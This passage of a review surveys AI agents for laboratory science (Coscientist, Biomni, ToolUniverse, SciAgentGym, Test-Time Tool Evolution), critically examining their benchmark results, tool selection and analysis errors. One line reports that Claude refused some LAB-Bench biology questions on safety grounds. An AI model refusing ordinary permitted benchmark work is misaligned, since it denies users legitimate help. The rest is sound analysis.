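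A manual can still be too general for the particular machine a lab has installed. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, connected to a flow-chemistry robot, whose agent reads both the manual and a live description of the equipment. The operator's table allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100%, but the live description listed only five settings for the installed reactor, so the agent used those five. Standard instrument drivers, which describe each machine in a common format, would make this kind of check easier.

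### From a web search to a mass spectrum

In the team's main test, Coscientist had to carry out two reactions that use a palladium catalyst to join carbon atoms. In the Suzuki reaction, an aryl halide (a carbon ring carrying an atom such as bromine or iodine) reacts with a boronic acid. In the Sonogashira reaction, the aryl halide reacts with an alkyne, a molecule with a triple bond. One plate on the robot held phenylboronic acid, the alkyne phenylacetylene, several aryl halides, two catalysts, two bases and a solvent. The other plate was on the heater-shaker.

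The Planner first searched the web for the reactions' conditions and proportions, then chose its reagents. In the run described in the preprint, it picked bromobenzene for the Suzuki reaction and iodobenzene for the Sonogashira. In other runs it made different choices, which it justified by reactivity or toxicity, but it never chose phenylboronic acid for the Sonogashira reaction.

Next, it calculated the volumes and wrote a Python program for the robot. The program used an incorrect method name for the heater-shaker module, so the Planner looked up the module's documentation and corrected the program, which then ran. The team analysed the mixtures by gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates the components and measures the masses of their fragments. A component emerging at 9.53 minutes matched biphenyl, the Suzuki product, and one at 12.92 minutes matched the expected Sonogashira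 product. These matches show that both products formed, but they do not measure how much of each.

Although people moved the plates by hand, Boiko and colleagues say that humans made no decisions. That is fair for the steps after the request, but people had stocked the plate with reagents that could make both reactions work. Another laboratory would struggle to repeat the run exactly because the Planner's choices varied and the team withheld the full code and prompts over safety concerns, including dual use. They released a simpler version instead.

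### An air bubble and a hint

The wrong method name was easy to fix because the software could not run it. At Emerald Cloud Lab, Coscientist's code for analysing a caffeine sample ran successfully, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample. None of Coscientist's modules caught this, and a system that counts a completed run as a success would have accepted the measurement. The researchers saw the bubble in the results and concluded that cloud laboratories need automated quality control. The Planner's code may not have been at fault, since the laboratory's own software had set most of the analysis conditions.

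In another test, three wells of a 96-well plate contained red, yellow and blue liquid, and Coscientist had to work out which colour was in which well. It took small samples, requested measurements of how much light they absorbed at each wavelength, and wrote code to find the peaks. The tools worked properly, but a person had to supply part of the reasoning by prompting Coscientist to think about how different colours absorb light. A red solution looks red because it absorbs mostly other colours, so a model that takes the absorption peak for the colour of the liquid will get the wrong answer even if the peak is correct.

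### Synthesis plans with and without web search

To measure what web search added, the team asked several models for syntheses of seven common compounds and graded the answers from 1 to 5. A score of 3 meant that the chemistry was correct but the answer gave no step-by-step procedure, and any lower score counted as a failure.

GPT-4 with web search scored 5 in every trial for paracetamol, aspirin, nitroaniline and phenolphthalein. It was also the only system to reach a score of 3 for ibuprofen, which every model without search got wrong. For nitroaniline, a model without search might suggest treating aniline directly with nitric acid, which looks plausible but gives a mixture with very little of the desired product. Among the models without search, only GPT-4 sometimes avoided this mistake.

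For ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, some models without search scored higher than models with it, possibly because these compounds are common enough to be well covered in the training data. GPT-3.5 with search did worse than GPT-4 with search, mainly because it did not follow the required output format. The scale combines correctness and detail in one score, and Boiko and colleagues acknowledge that the grading was subjective.

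A good written plan is also weak evidence of practical skill. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports that a 2025 *Nature Communications* study of agents in laboratory work found that success at answering questions in a field did not reliably carry over to laboratory competence.

### Choosing reaction conditions

The last experiment tested whether GPT-4 could use earlier results to choose better reaction conditions. Other researchers had already measured the yield of every combination of ingredients in a set of Suzuki reactions and a set of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, which join carbon to nitrogen, so the team could look up each result in a table instead of running the reaction. In each trial, GPT-4 made up to 20 attempts. For each attempt, it proposed a combination of ingredients such as a ligand, a base and a solvent, explained its choice and then saw the yield. Twenty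 attempts covered 5.2% of the about 385 Suzuki combinations and 6.9% of the about 290 Buchwald–Hartwig combinations.

The measure was the normalised advantage of each attempt:

*A*ₜ = (*y*ₜ − *y*_mean) / (*y*_max − *y*_mean)

Here *y*ₜ is the yield of attempt *t*, *y*_mean is the average yield over all combinations, and *y*_max is the best possible yield. Suppose the average is 40% and the best is 90%. A first attempt that yields 65% scores 0.5, and a second that yields 30% scores −0.2. Random choices score zero on average. The normalised maximum advantage is the best score so far, so it stays at 0.5 after the second attempt. It never falls, even for random choices, so a comparison needs another method with the same number of attempts.

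That other method was Bayesian optimisation, a standard way to plan experiments. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the yield of each untried combination, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. A formula then selects the next experiment, balancing a high predicted yield against the value of exploring combinations whose yields are uncertain.

On the Suzuki data, GPT-4 beat Bayesian optimisation on both measures. Including ten random results in the prompt improved GPT-4's first guesses but not the best result it had found by the end. GPT-3.5 often failed to write its choice in the required format, so it produced few data points. On the Buchwald–Hartwig data, GPT-4 did about equally well with compound names and with SMILES.

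Bayesian optimisation's average choice stayed close to random throughout. Boiko and colleagues caution that it may have explored more, so the maximum is the better comparison. They also could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen the data in training, though they argue its first guesses would have been better if it had.

*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison by the same group. It covered 18 language models, six versions of Bayesian optimisation and six datasets, including both of the earlier ones. Each method ran 20 campaigns of 20 experiments per dataset. The best language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five datasets with a single goal. Their advantage was large on the Buchwald–Hartwig data, where good conditions are rare. They also did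 well on a recently published dataset that was unlikely to be in their training data, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation.

Other results were less favourable to language models. Bayesian optimisation performed strongly on the Suzuki yields, where GPT-4 had beaten it in 2023, although this time the search also included the choice of starting materials. It outperformed the language models on a less familiar reaction with two goals, where repeated measurements sometimes disagreed. MacKnight and colleagues suggest that language models may give too much weight to a single high result. Some models also repeatedly proposed the same experiment despite an instruction not to, which a few lines of code could prevent.

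### Whether the model learns from its results

GPT-4's normalised advantage rose during the games, which Boiko and colleagues took as a sign that it was learning from the yields. This is reasonable evidence, since a model that ignored the results would presumably start with its best guesses and then do worse.

A more direct test is to give the model false results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) did this in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* with an agent that chose which genes to switch off to produce a certain effect in cells. They shuffled the results so that each gene came with another gene's measurement. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent found an average of 59.4 relevant genes on one dataset with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. On another dataset, it found 78.8 and 79.4. The model apparently relied on its training to choose genes and made no use of the experimental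 results.

The two findings may both be right. Gupta and colleagues' agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, whereas GPT-4 saw each yield before making its next choice. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that newer reasoning models working alone did best with one experiment at a time. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also found that reasoning models did not rely only on their prior knowledge, but none of the configurations it tested matched the best statistical model on average.

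This makes it attractive to combine the two methods. Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*, use a language model to make the predictions inside Bayesian optimisation. Cissé and colleagues found that their hybrids beat Bayesian optimisation alone. On a broad set of optimisation problems, *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) let an agent make the early choices and then handed the search to a numerical optimiser. The language model's knowledge was useful at the start, but the optimiser could do the rest equally well, scoring 0.570 against 0.569 when the agent continued to the end.

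### What later laboratories changed

The largest demonstration since Coscientist is *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, in which Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply from the contents of broken-up cells. In six months, GPT-5 designed 480 plates containing 29,527 different mixtures. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 they calculated from the best published recipe.

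Coscientist wrote code for its instruments, whereas GPT-5 filled in a structured description of each plate. A program rejected any design that broke the rules on layout, volumes, controls or repeats, and Ginkgo's software turned the accepted designs into instructions for the machines. Each mixture appeared four times on a plate, which helped to expose bad measurements. GPT-5 noted early on that the copies differed too much, and the staff then changed several stock solutions, which brought the typical variation down from over 40% to 17%. Coscientist's test used a single injection of caffeine, so there were no repeats to compare.

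Besides loading reagents, people improved the cell extract and the DNA between rounds, and they gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper with the published recipe. Costs fell sharply after these changes, so GPT-5 was not solely responsible for the saving.

Other results favour leaving less of the search to the language model. *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, by Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, compared a language model with a team of chemists on a robotic system. According to Möller and colleagues' summary, the model kept to a narrow range of mixtures and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. With the same limit of 160 experiments, the chemists tried more varied mixtures and found a more active catalyst. They spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning, while the model spent about one hour.

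In Möller and colleagues' own system, La Agente Óptima, the agent writes a program to do the repetitive work. The program runs Bayesian optimisation with the same settings every time, and the agent steps in when something needs interpretation. On the flow-chemistry robot, the system raised a reaction's yield from 30.0% to 58.8% in 23 experiments. A human-directed campaign reached 70.9%, but took 50 experiments and more than twice as much starting material. The agent's campaign was 13% cheaper, even including the cost of the language model.

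A fixed program also repeats its mistakes. In another campaign, the goal was a liquid whose droplets meet a surface at an angle of 65°. The agent's program recorded every failed measurement as 180°, a very bad result. Two failures happened near the best mixtures found so far, so the optimiser learned to avoid that region. An experimenter traced the failures to a lamp that had shifted slightly and disrupted the image analysis. The agent could not see the lamp, but when it reviewed the data, it recognised that failed measurements should count as missing. It corrected the program with the operator's approval and kept the valid results. The best angle it reached was 67.8°.

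An agent with access to raw data can check whether a result is valid. In the first flow-chemistry experiment, the reported yield was exactly zero, which could have meant that either the reaction or the analysis had failed. When the operator asked the agent to investigate, it retrieved the original spectrum, confirmed that the instrument had completed the planned scans, and found no peak where the product should have been. The reaction had failed, so the optimiser could use the zero as a valid result.

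## Biomni and ToolUniverse: choosing among hundreds of tools

Coscientist's software searched 14 sections of one manual to find the commands for a heater-shaker. Biomedical research uses hundreds of databases, analysis packages and prediction models, so an agent that works across the field has to find the right tools before it can call them. Biomni, from Stanford University, selects a few resources and then writes code that combines them. ToolUniverse, from Harvard, gives any language model a search engine for tools and a standard way to call the tools it finds.

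### Why a model can't read every description

The only information a model has about a tool is its name, description and schema, which all take up space in its context. The ToolUniverse library held 2,777 tools in July 2026. If a typical description takes 150 tokens, a rough guess based on a short description, the full list would take more than 400,000 tokens before the user asks anything. At the same length, ChemCrow's 18 tools would take about 2,700.

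Even if the whole list of tools fit in a model's context, the model would still have to tell similar tools apart. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *ToolUniverse* that overlapping functions complicate the choice, and their library contains examples. One of its ready-made workflows monitors drug safety and another detects adverse drug events. Both descriptions name the same US database of side-effect reports and the same three statistics, so a model has little basis for choosing between them.

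Showing the model a short selection of tools reduces both problems, but the model can't call a tool that was left out. This matters less for Biomni, which can often write the missing analysis itself, than for a model limited to ready-made tools, which has to search again.

### How Biomni's tools came from the literature

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Biomni*, used a language model to find out which tools biologists need. The model listed the tasks, software and databases in the 100 most recent papers from each of the 25 subject categories of bioRxiv, a biology preprint website. The team kept the 16 fields closest to drug discovery and clinical medicine, which left about 1,900 recurring tasks. They then removed duplicates and anything a model could do with a few lines of code. Scientists and coding agents wrote tools for the specialised tasks that remained, and each tool had to pass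 a test case.

The resulting collection had 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026), which announced the journal version in *Science*, gives the same numbers. It describes the collection as spanning all 25 categories, although the preprint's method had dropped nine of them. Refractor's *First 'co-scientist' agent set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries* reports 82 tools, 108 packages and 68 databases listed on Biomni's website. Because the collection changes, a laboratory that wants to repeat an analysis needs to record which version it used.

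Huang and colleagues acknowledge that reading only recent papers may miss older methods that are still useful. It would also miss widely used methods that researchers don't bother to mention.

### Selecting resources and writing code

When a user asks Biomni a question, a separate language model reads the list of functions, datasets and packages and picks the ones that seem relevant. The main model then writes a numbered plan and carries it out by writing programs in Python, R or Bash. It reads the output of each program and revises the plan before writing the next. A single program can call a specialised tool, filter the output with an ordinary package and repeat both steps for every gene in a list.

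*A Research Agent for All Biology* describes another check, in which a second copy of Claude 4 Sonnet judges whether each intermediate step followed a proper procedure or included something made up. The agent repeats any step that fails. The judge is the same model as the agent, so it may share the agent's misunderstandings.

On eight kinds of research task, Biomni typically took 6 to 24 steps. It used one to eight software packages, up to three local datasets and at most four specialised tools. Even if each kind of task had needed four different tools, Biomni would have used only 32 of its 150 specialised tools. The scores therefore give no information about most of the toolset. The usage counts also suggest that Biomni relied heavily on ordinary packages and newly written code.

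Similarly, *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, points out that Biomni's breadth does not show that it is good at pathology, and that its developers did not test it on a prospective cohort of pathology patients. The review adds that restricting an agent to a few tools can make it easier to validate but doesn't guarantee greater accuracy.

### Biomni's scores

Huang and colleagues tested Biomni on part of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology. On questions that require a database, Biomni scored 74.4%, human experts 74.7%, and a simpler coding agent 40.8%. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, Biomni scored 81.9% and the experts 78.8%. The team had refined Biomni's tools and database connections on other questions from the same benchmark, which probably raised its scores.

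They made no such preparations for 52 biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Biomni scored 17.3%, the coding agent 12.8% and the language model alone 6.0%. Biomni's lead over the coding agent was two or three correct answers.

The eight research tasks included diagnosing rare diseases, finding new uses for existing drugs and labelling cell types. Biomni's average relative gain was 402.3% over Claude 3.7 Sonnet without tools and 43.0% over the coding agent. Such averages can mislead, because a rise from 2% to 20% on a single task counts as a gain of 900%. The comparison with the coding agent is more informative because both agents could run code.

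In February 2026, the company Phylo tested Biomni Lab, its newer version of Biomni, on BixBench, a benchmark in which agents analyse real biological datasets. Phylo's *Evaluating AI agents in biology* reports that Biomni Lab scored 52.2%, compared with 39.5% for Claude Code, a general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6. General agents may be closer on other tests. Scripps AI Enablement describes another test, BiomniBench, which assesses how an agent works and bases its categories on 32,014 queries to Biomni. The best published configuration on BiomniBench used Claude Code.

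### Comparisons with experts and with real data

The most careful comparison of Biomni with people concerned molecular cloning, in which a biologist inserts a piece of DNA into a plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria can copy. Biomni, Claude 3.7, a master's graduate with cloning experience and a postdoc with more than five years of it each planned ten cloning tasks. Reviewers who didn't know who wrote each plan rated Biomni's as accurate and complete as the postdoc's. The less experienced biologist's plans were often incomplete. One person at each level is too few to tell how Biomni compares with experts in general.

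A scientist then followed one of Biomni's protocols in the laboratory to insert the code for a guide RNA into a plasmid. The guide RNA directs the gene-cutting enzyme Cas9 to the human gene B2M. The scientist sequenced the DNA from two bacterial colonies, and both sequences matched the design exactly. This confirms that the plasmid was correct, but not that the guide switches off B2M in cells.

Another case study shows the risk of leaving a whole analysis to the agent. A researcher gave Biomni 458 files of wearable-sensor data from 30 people and asked for meaningful patterns in body heat. Biomni inferred mealtimes from rises in blood glucose, compared skin temperature before and after meals, and wrote a report. This took 40 minutes. Jure Leskovec, the paper's senior author, estimates that a person would have needed at least 60 hours.

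Biomni reported that temperature rose after meals by an average of 2.19 °C, with a median of 1.10 °C and a range from −0.11 °C to 15.56 °C. A meal can't plausibly warm someone's skin by 15 °C. A loose sensor or a move from cold air into a warm room is much more likely. The average is also twice the median, which suggests that a few extreme values distorted it. Huang and colleagues nevertheless present the range as a sign of different metabolic types. A rule to flag implausible changes would take one line of code. According to the medical reference service epocrates, Biomni's makers stress that a scientist has to verify its work because it can produce plausible but wrong results.

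### ToolUniverse's common specification

Every tool in ToolUniverse has a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs and outputs. A model calls every tool in the same format, whether it is a database, a prediction model or a program on a private server. *From Models to Scientists* (Gao, Zhu and Zitnik, 2025) compares ToolUniverse with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which sets out how a model discovers and calls tools, but not how it should choose among hundreds of them, combine them or interpret specialised data. ToolUniverse adds a search function, a standard output format and a way to chain tools into workflows. It also reviews tools before admitting them, which MCP leaves to whoever runs the server. A model can still connect to ToolUniverse through MCP.

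Of the 2,777 tools, 2,421 retrieve information from datasets, and only 89 are machine-learning models. Another 179 return installation instructions and examples for software packages without running the software. The size of the library is therefore a poor measure of how many different analyses it can perform.

Biomni has a single function for each large online database, which accepts a question in plain English and uses a language model to write the query. ToolUniverse instead has many narrow functions, including at least nine for Open Targets, a platform that links genes, diseases and drugs. Biomni's approach keeps the list of tools short, but the language model inside the function can write the wrong query without the model that called the function detecting the error. In ToolUniverse, a fixed program writes the query, but the model has to find the right function first.

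### Three ways to search for a tool

Tool Finder, the search component of ToolUniverse, offers three methods. The simplest compares the words in a request with those in each tool's name and description:

relevance = TF × IDF × log(1 + QF)

TF (term frequency) measures how often a word appears in the description, IDF (inverse document frequency) is high for words that few descriptions contain, and QF is how often the word appears in the request. Suppose "splice" appears in five of the 2,777 descriptions and "protein" in 500. With the usual definition, IDF is ln(2,777/5) = 6.3 for "splice" and ln(2,777/500) = 1.7 for "protein", so a match on "splice" counts almost four times as much. Matches in a tool's name get the largest bonus. This method takes little compute and is deterministic, but it can miss a tool whose description uses different words from the request.

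Embedding search matches texts by meaning, as Coscientist's search of manuals does. Gao and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter embedding model on artificial requests paired with tool descriptions, so it may do less well on requests that researchers write themselves.

In the third method, a language model reads descriptions of candidate tools and picks one or a sequence of them. It can work out that an abstract request needs several steps, but it can only consider as many candidates as fit in its context.

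Gao and colleagues compared the three methods and used the results to decide which embedding models to include, but the paper gives no accuracy figures, so anyone choosing between the methods has to test them. The most useful measure would be how often the right tool appears among the few shown to the model, because the model can reject a wrong tool but can't find a missing one without another search.

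### One question traced through ToolUniverse

In one worked example, the question is whether the gene BLM is a good target for cancer drugs, and whether ML216, a molecule that blocks the BLM protein, could become such a drug. BLM helps repair DNA, and people who inherit two broken copies have a high risk of cancer, so blocking it might be dangerous.

At one point, the agent needs molecules similar to ML216. Tool Finder's candidates would include a search of ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules. The agent then writes a call like this:

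```json
{
  "name": "ChEMBL_search_similar_molecules",
  "arguments": {"query": "ML216", "similarity_threshold": 70}
}
```

The Tool Caller component checks the arguments against the schema, loads the tool if it isn't already in memory, runs it, and returns the result or an error message. The schema requires a whole number for the threshold, so Tool Caller should reject 0.7. But the limits of 0 and 100 appear only in the text of the description, so a check against the schema alone would accept 700.

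The default similarity threshold is 80%. The five molecules in the example were 72% to 78% similar to ML216, so the default would have excluded them all. The agent must have set a lower threshold, which means the model determined how similar a molecule had to be for the tool to return it.

The table lists the main steps.

| Question | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which diseases involve BLM? | Open Targets | 464 associations, including many cancers |
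| Do cancer cells need it? | DepMap, through Open Targets | 94 of 1,258 cell lines (7.5%) depend on it |
| Is its structure known? | AlphaFold and PDBe | The predicted model is partly unreliable, but good experimental structures exist |
| Is there a precedent? | Europe PMC | Drugs against a related protein, WRN, are in clinical trials |
| Is ML216 safe? | ADMET-AI | Liver-injury score of 0.99 out of 1 |
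| Are similar molecules safer? | ChEMBL and ADMET-AI | Liver-injury scores of 0.987 to 0.992 |

The agent concluded that ML216 is a research chemical rather than a promising drug, and that its liver risk may come from the core of the molecule. It also concluded that BLM might be a target in certain cancers, but the evidence for this is less convincing. The analysis counts a cell line as dependent on a gene if its score is below −0.5. The most dependent group averaged −0.47 across only eight cell lines, and the next averaged −0.44 across five, so neither average met the cutoff. Among many small groups, a few will look unusual by chance. Gao and colleagues call the BLM result the turning point of the case, though they present the conclusion as a hypothesis to test.

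A reader can trace each number to a tool call, and so can find this weakness in minutes. But the standard format doesn't affect how much weight the model gives to eight cell lines.

### What the library added to the scores

Gao and colleagues gave two general coding agents the same LAB-Bench questions that Biomni had answered, 60 about databases and 70 about sequences. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

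| System | Database questions | Sequence questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biomni, 2025 | 74.4 | 81.9 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 56.7 | 94.3 |
| Claude Code with ToolUniverse | 78.3 | 99.5 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 81.1 | 91.4 |
| Codex with ToolUniverse | 92.8 | 96.2 |

The library helped both agents, mostly on the database questions. Claude refused some questions on safety grounds, and these refusals counted as wrong answers with or without the library.

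The comparison with Biomni mainly shows how much language models have improved, because Codex without ToolUniverse already beat Biomni's 2025 scores on both sets. Comparing Codex with and without the library is a much better test, though imperfect, because Codex was also told to use tools when it had the library. The test doesn't show which part of ToolUniverse helped, since a good search function and a good set of databases would both raise these scores.

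### How much the wording of a description matters

ToolUniverse includes a component that rewrites tool descriptions. It generates test inputs, runs the tool, compares the results with the description and proposes a better version. A language model then scores the new text from 0 to 10 on qualities such as clarity and accuracy. The process normally stops when the score reaches 8 or after three rounds. Gao and colleagues don't report whether the new descriptions led models to choose the right tool more often, and a description can be clear and accurate without distinguishing a tool from similar ones.

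In tests of ZETA, the image-analysis system, rules on when to use each of its five routes helped most models a great deal with segmentation. Models presumably confuse similar tools at least as often when choosing from a library of thousands. For the two drug-safety workflows, a sentence on when to use each would probably help more than a fuller description of what each does.

Wording also affects whether a tool reaches the model at all. Keyword search can't match a term that is missing from the tool's name and description, and embedding search also depends on the description. Developers who add a tool should therefore describe it with the words its users would use.

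### SciAgentGym: longer chains of calls

An agent that finds the right tool may still need to use several others to complete a task. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment with 1,780 typed tools for physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Its test has 259 tasks, grouped by length into L1 (up to three steps), L2 (four to seven) and L3 (eight or more). A task counts as solved only if the agent answers all its sub-questions correctly. The team left out tasks that four leading models solved more than half the time on average.

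An agent can load all the tools for one subfield or only selected ones. In one published example, the agent had 53 tools to choose from, so the example tests how well it combines tools more than how well it finds them among 1,780.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that some of the models solved. These models date from 2025 or earlier, apart from SciAgent-8B, which the team trained.

| Model | All, no tools | All, with tools | L1 | L2 | L3 |
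|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.3 | 41.3 | 58.8 | 38.4 | 34.6 |
| Grok-4-1 | 30.4 | 40.3 | 50.0 | 43.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 35.9 | 57.4 | 36.5 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8 | 32.6 | 54.2 | 33.6 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 23.0 | 23.9 | 57.1 | 22.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 18.4 | 23.4 | 44.4 | 25.2 | 7.0 |
| SciAgent-8B | 23.3 | 30.1 | 45.5 | 30.5 | 20.3 |

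Longer chains fail more often even if no single step gets harder. The drop from L1 to L3 is therefore not enough on its own to support Shen and colleagues' interpretation that models struggle to keep their reasoning coherent over long tasks. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5's 58.8% on tasks of up to three steps would imply at most 24% on tasks of eight or more (0.588 to the power 8/3), but it solved 34.6%. The large Qwen model did almost as well as GPT-5 on short tasks, but it solved only 4.6% of long ones, where the same calculation gives at most 22%, so it does seem to have a particular problem with long tasks.

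Repeated calls are a likely cause. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 calls per task, and GPT-5 averaged 3.41. The team also examined 6,617 errors across all models. The median model responded to an error message 32.9% of the time and adjusted the faulty input 6.6% of the time, but Kraishan's agents noticed most explicit errors. The models, tasks and measures differ, but the gap suggests that a helpful error message is not enough for a weak model.

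### Training on how tools fit together

To train a model on longer chains, Shen and colleagues built a graph in which tool *u* connects to tool *v* if at least one of *u*'s outputs has a type that *v* accepts as an input. For example, a tool that converts a chemical name to SMILES connects to one that computes a molecule's shape from SMILES.

The software picks a path through this graph and runs the tools on real inputs. A language model then writes a question that the path answers, without giving away the exact intermediate results. The answer comes from running the tools, so the software has already carried out a solution to the question. If a call fails, the software corrects the input and keeps both attempts so that the model can learn to recover.

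Matching types doesn't guarantee that a chain makes sense. A pH and a temperature can both be decimal numbers, so the graph could connect a tool that returns one to a tool that needs the other. The software favours paths in a typical scientific order, from database query to calculation to analysis, which should exclude some but not all of these chains.

Training on 11,074 examples raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score with tools from 23.4% to 30.1%, higher than the 235-billion-parameter model's 23.9%. The score rose from 7.0% to 20.3% on the longest tasks but barely changed on short ones, from 44.4% to 45.5%. The trained model also made fewer tool calls.

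Several comparisons help explain the gain. Training on general tools such as calendars and web search lowered the score to 18.5%. Training only on physics tools raised it to 28.2%, and the model also improved in chemistry and materials science. Training on the full mixture minus the examples of recovering from errors gave a score of 26.6%. The team didn't compare paths from the graph with randomly chosen sequences of tools, so it is unclear how much the graph contributed.

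### One call at a time, or a program

ToolUniverse agents usually make one call at a time, while Biomni writes programs. The difference is easy to see in the last step of the BLM example, where the agent needs liver-injury scores for five molecules. With the field names simplified, a program could do it like this:

```python
scores = []
for smiles in similar_molecules:
    result = call_tool("ADMETAI_predict_toxicity", {"smiles": smiles})
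    scores.append(result["liver_injury"])
print(min(scores), max(scores))
```

With separate calls, the model would write five requests and read five full sets of predictions, whereas with the program it takes one step and reads two numbers. This saves little for five molecules, but it makes the task possible for 50,000. However, the model doesn't receive anything the program doesn't print, including the predicted risk to the heart, which ranged from 0.45 to 0.67 across the five molecules and might help a chemist choose between them.

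Huang and colleagues compared Biomni with a version that used a ReAct loop instead of planning in code. The standard version did 20.4% better in relative terms, averaged over the eight research tasks. This is good evidence for code on tasks that involve a lot of data processing, but it comes from one system and a 2025 model.

Code has its clearest advantage with large datasets. In one case study, Biomni analysed data from 336,162 cell nuclei from human embryos to find which genes control bone development. The data stayed in files and variables, and the model read only summaries. Over about five hours, Biomni ran ten stages of analysis, fixed mismatched variable names and identified several genes already known to regulate it. A scientist had given Biomni detailed instructions, so it did not choose the method entirely on its own.

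A single call can also handle a large dataset if the tool reads a file. One ToolUniverse workflow compared 63,677 genes in treated and untreated airway cells and returned the 4,028 whose activity had changed. But the model can only do what the tool's designer built in, so it would need another tool or a program to remove a faulty sample first. ToolUniverse therefore also allows programs that call several tools, and it can generate new tools, which a person must review before they are added to the library.

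Separate calls are easier to check because the software validates each input and can log each result, but a fixed tool can still hide an important choice. In another example, ToolUniverse analysed a trial of the BCG vaccine in healthcare workers and found that vaccinated participants had higher odds of more severe adverse events (an odds ratio of 1.53). The tool includes only people with at least one recorded event, so the result describes how severe the events were among those people, not whether the vaccine made events more likely. If the model had written a program instead, the line that drops the other participants would be visible, though a busy reviewer might miss it. A reviewer needs to learn about such a choice only once for a fixed tool, but has to read every new program because the model may write a different one each time.

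## Test-Time Tool Evolution: an agent that writes its own tools

ToolUniverse can generate a new tool, but a person has to review it before it joins the library. *Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system without that review, called Test-Time Tool Evolution (TTE). Its agent writes missing functions while it answers a question and keeps them for later questions. "Test time" is when a model is in use rather than in training. The model's weights stay the same, and only the library changes.

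The argument for Test-Time Tool Evolution (TTE) is that a fixed library of scientific tools will always have gaps. Developers can collect ready-made interfaces in bulk for everyday services such as weather and hotel booking, but scientific functions are scattered and follow no common format, so collecting them all by hand is impractical. Nobody can predict which function a new problem will need, either. Biomni fills such gaps with code for the task at hand, whereas TTE turns the new code into tools.

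### From a question to a new function

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the molar mass of a gas with a density of 1.23 kg/m³ at 330 K and 20 kPa. The language model first splits the problem into four calculations: converting the density to grams per litre, converting the pressure to pascals, finding the volume of one mole, and multiplying that volume by the density.

For each step, the software uses embeddings to search the library for a function with a similar description. If the best match is close enough, the agent uses it. Here the library had functions for every step except the molar volume, so the model wrote one. In simplified form:

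```python
def calculate_molar_volume(pressure_pa, temperature_k):
    return 1000 * 8.314 * temperature_k / pressure_pa   # litres
```

A verifier checks the new function's syntax, runs it and applies a "domain" check. If the function fails, the agent falls back on ordinary reasoning or a one-off program. If it passes, the model breaks it into smaller parts where possible. A function that solves a whole electroplating problem is useful only when a very similar problem comes up, but one that converts electric charge to moles of electrons can help with any electrolysis problem.

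The software then compares each part with the functions already in the library and rejects it as a duplicate if the similarity is above 0.8. In the tests, the library could hold 500 functions. When the library exceeds its limit, the software deletes functions that agents have rarely used.

Both rules have drawbacks. Deleting rarely used functions removes the kind that fixed libraries lack. And a corrected version of a faulty function closely resembles the original, so the software may reject it as a duplicate. The published algorithm would then add one to the faulty function's usage count, which helps protect that function from deletion.

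### How TTE scored

Lu and colleagues tested TTE on two existing sets of science problems, SciBench and SciEval, and on SciEvo, their own set of 1,590 problems drawn from those two sets and a private materials collection. They also used TTE to build SciEvo's library of 925 functions, keeping only those that had helped produce a correct answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model.

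| Method | Where its code comes from | SciBench | SciEval | SciEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | no code | 27 | 18 | 33 |
| Program of thought | a program for each question | 31 | 21 | 36 |
| Creator | tools written for specific problems | 27 | 22 | 49 |
| KTCE | a toolset generated in advance | 37 | 24 | 55 |
| CheMatAgent | a fixed chemistry and materials library | 34 | 23 | 56 |
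| TTE | an empty library that grows | 45 | 30 | 62 |

The comparison with CheMatAgent comes closest to testing the paper's argument. TTE scored 6 to 11 points higher, but CheMatAgent's roughly 130 tools don't cover physics or general mathematics, and more than half of SciEvo's functions are for physics. The result supports the claim that fixed libraries have gaps, but it doesn't show that a model's own functions are better than validated ones where both exist.

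It is also unclear how much TTE improves on a model without tools. The table implies a gain of 29 points on SciEvo. But in the paper's breakdown by subject, the same model without tools averages about 53%, which would reduce the gain to about 9 points. The prompts may have differed, but Lu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

Splitting the question into steps helped the agent find the right function. With a library of 100 functions, a small Qwen model averaged 36.4% when the software searched for each step separately and 31.3% when it searched with the whole question. Larger libraries did not reliably help. GPT-4o's chemistry score fell from 63.8% with 100 functions to 57.8% with 500, probably because the search returned similar functions instead of the right one. The team did not test TTE without the verifier, without splitting functions into parts or without pruning, so the results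 don't show how much each contributed.

In another experiment, TTE started with a library of materials-science functions and then worked on physics problems. The model scored 53.5% without tools, 58.5% with the materials functions, and 61.8% when it could also write new ones. More than half of the gain therefore came from the existing functions.

### What the tests on a new function establish
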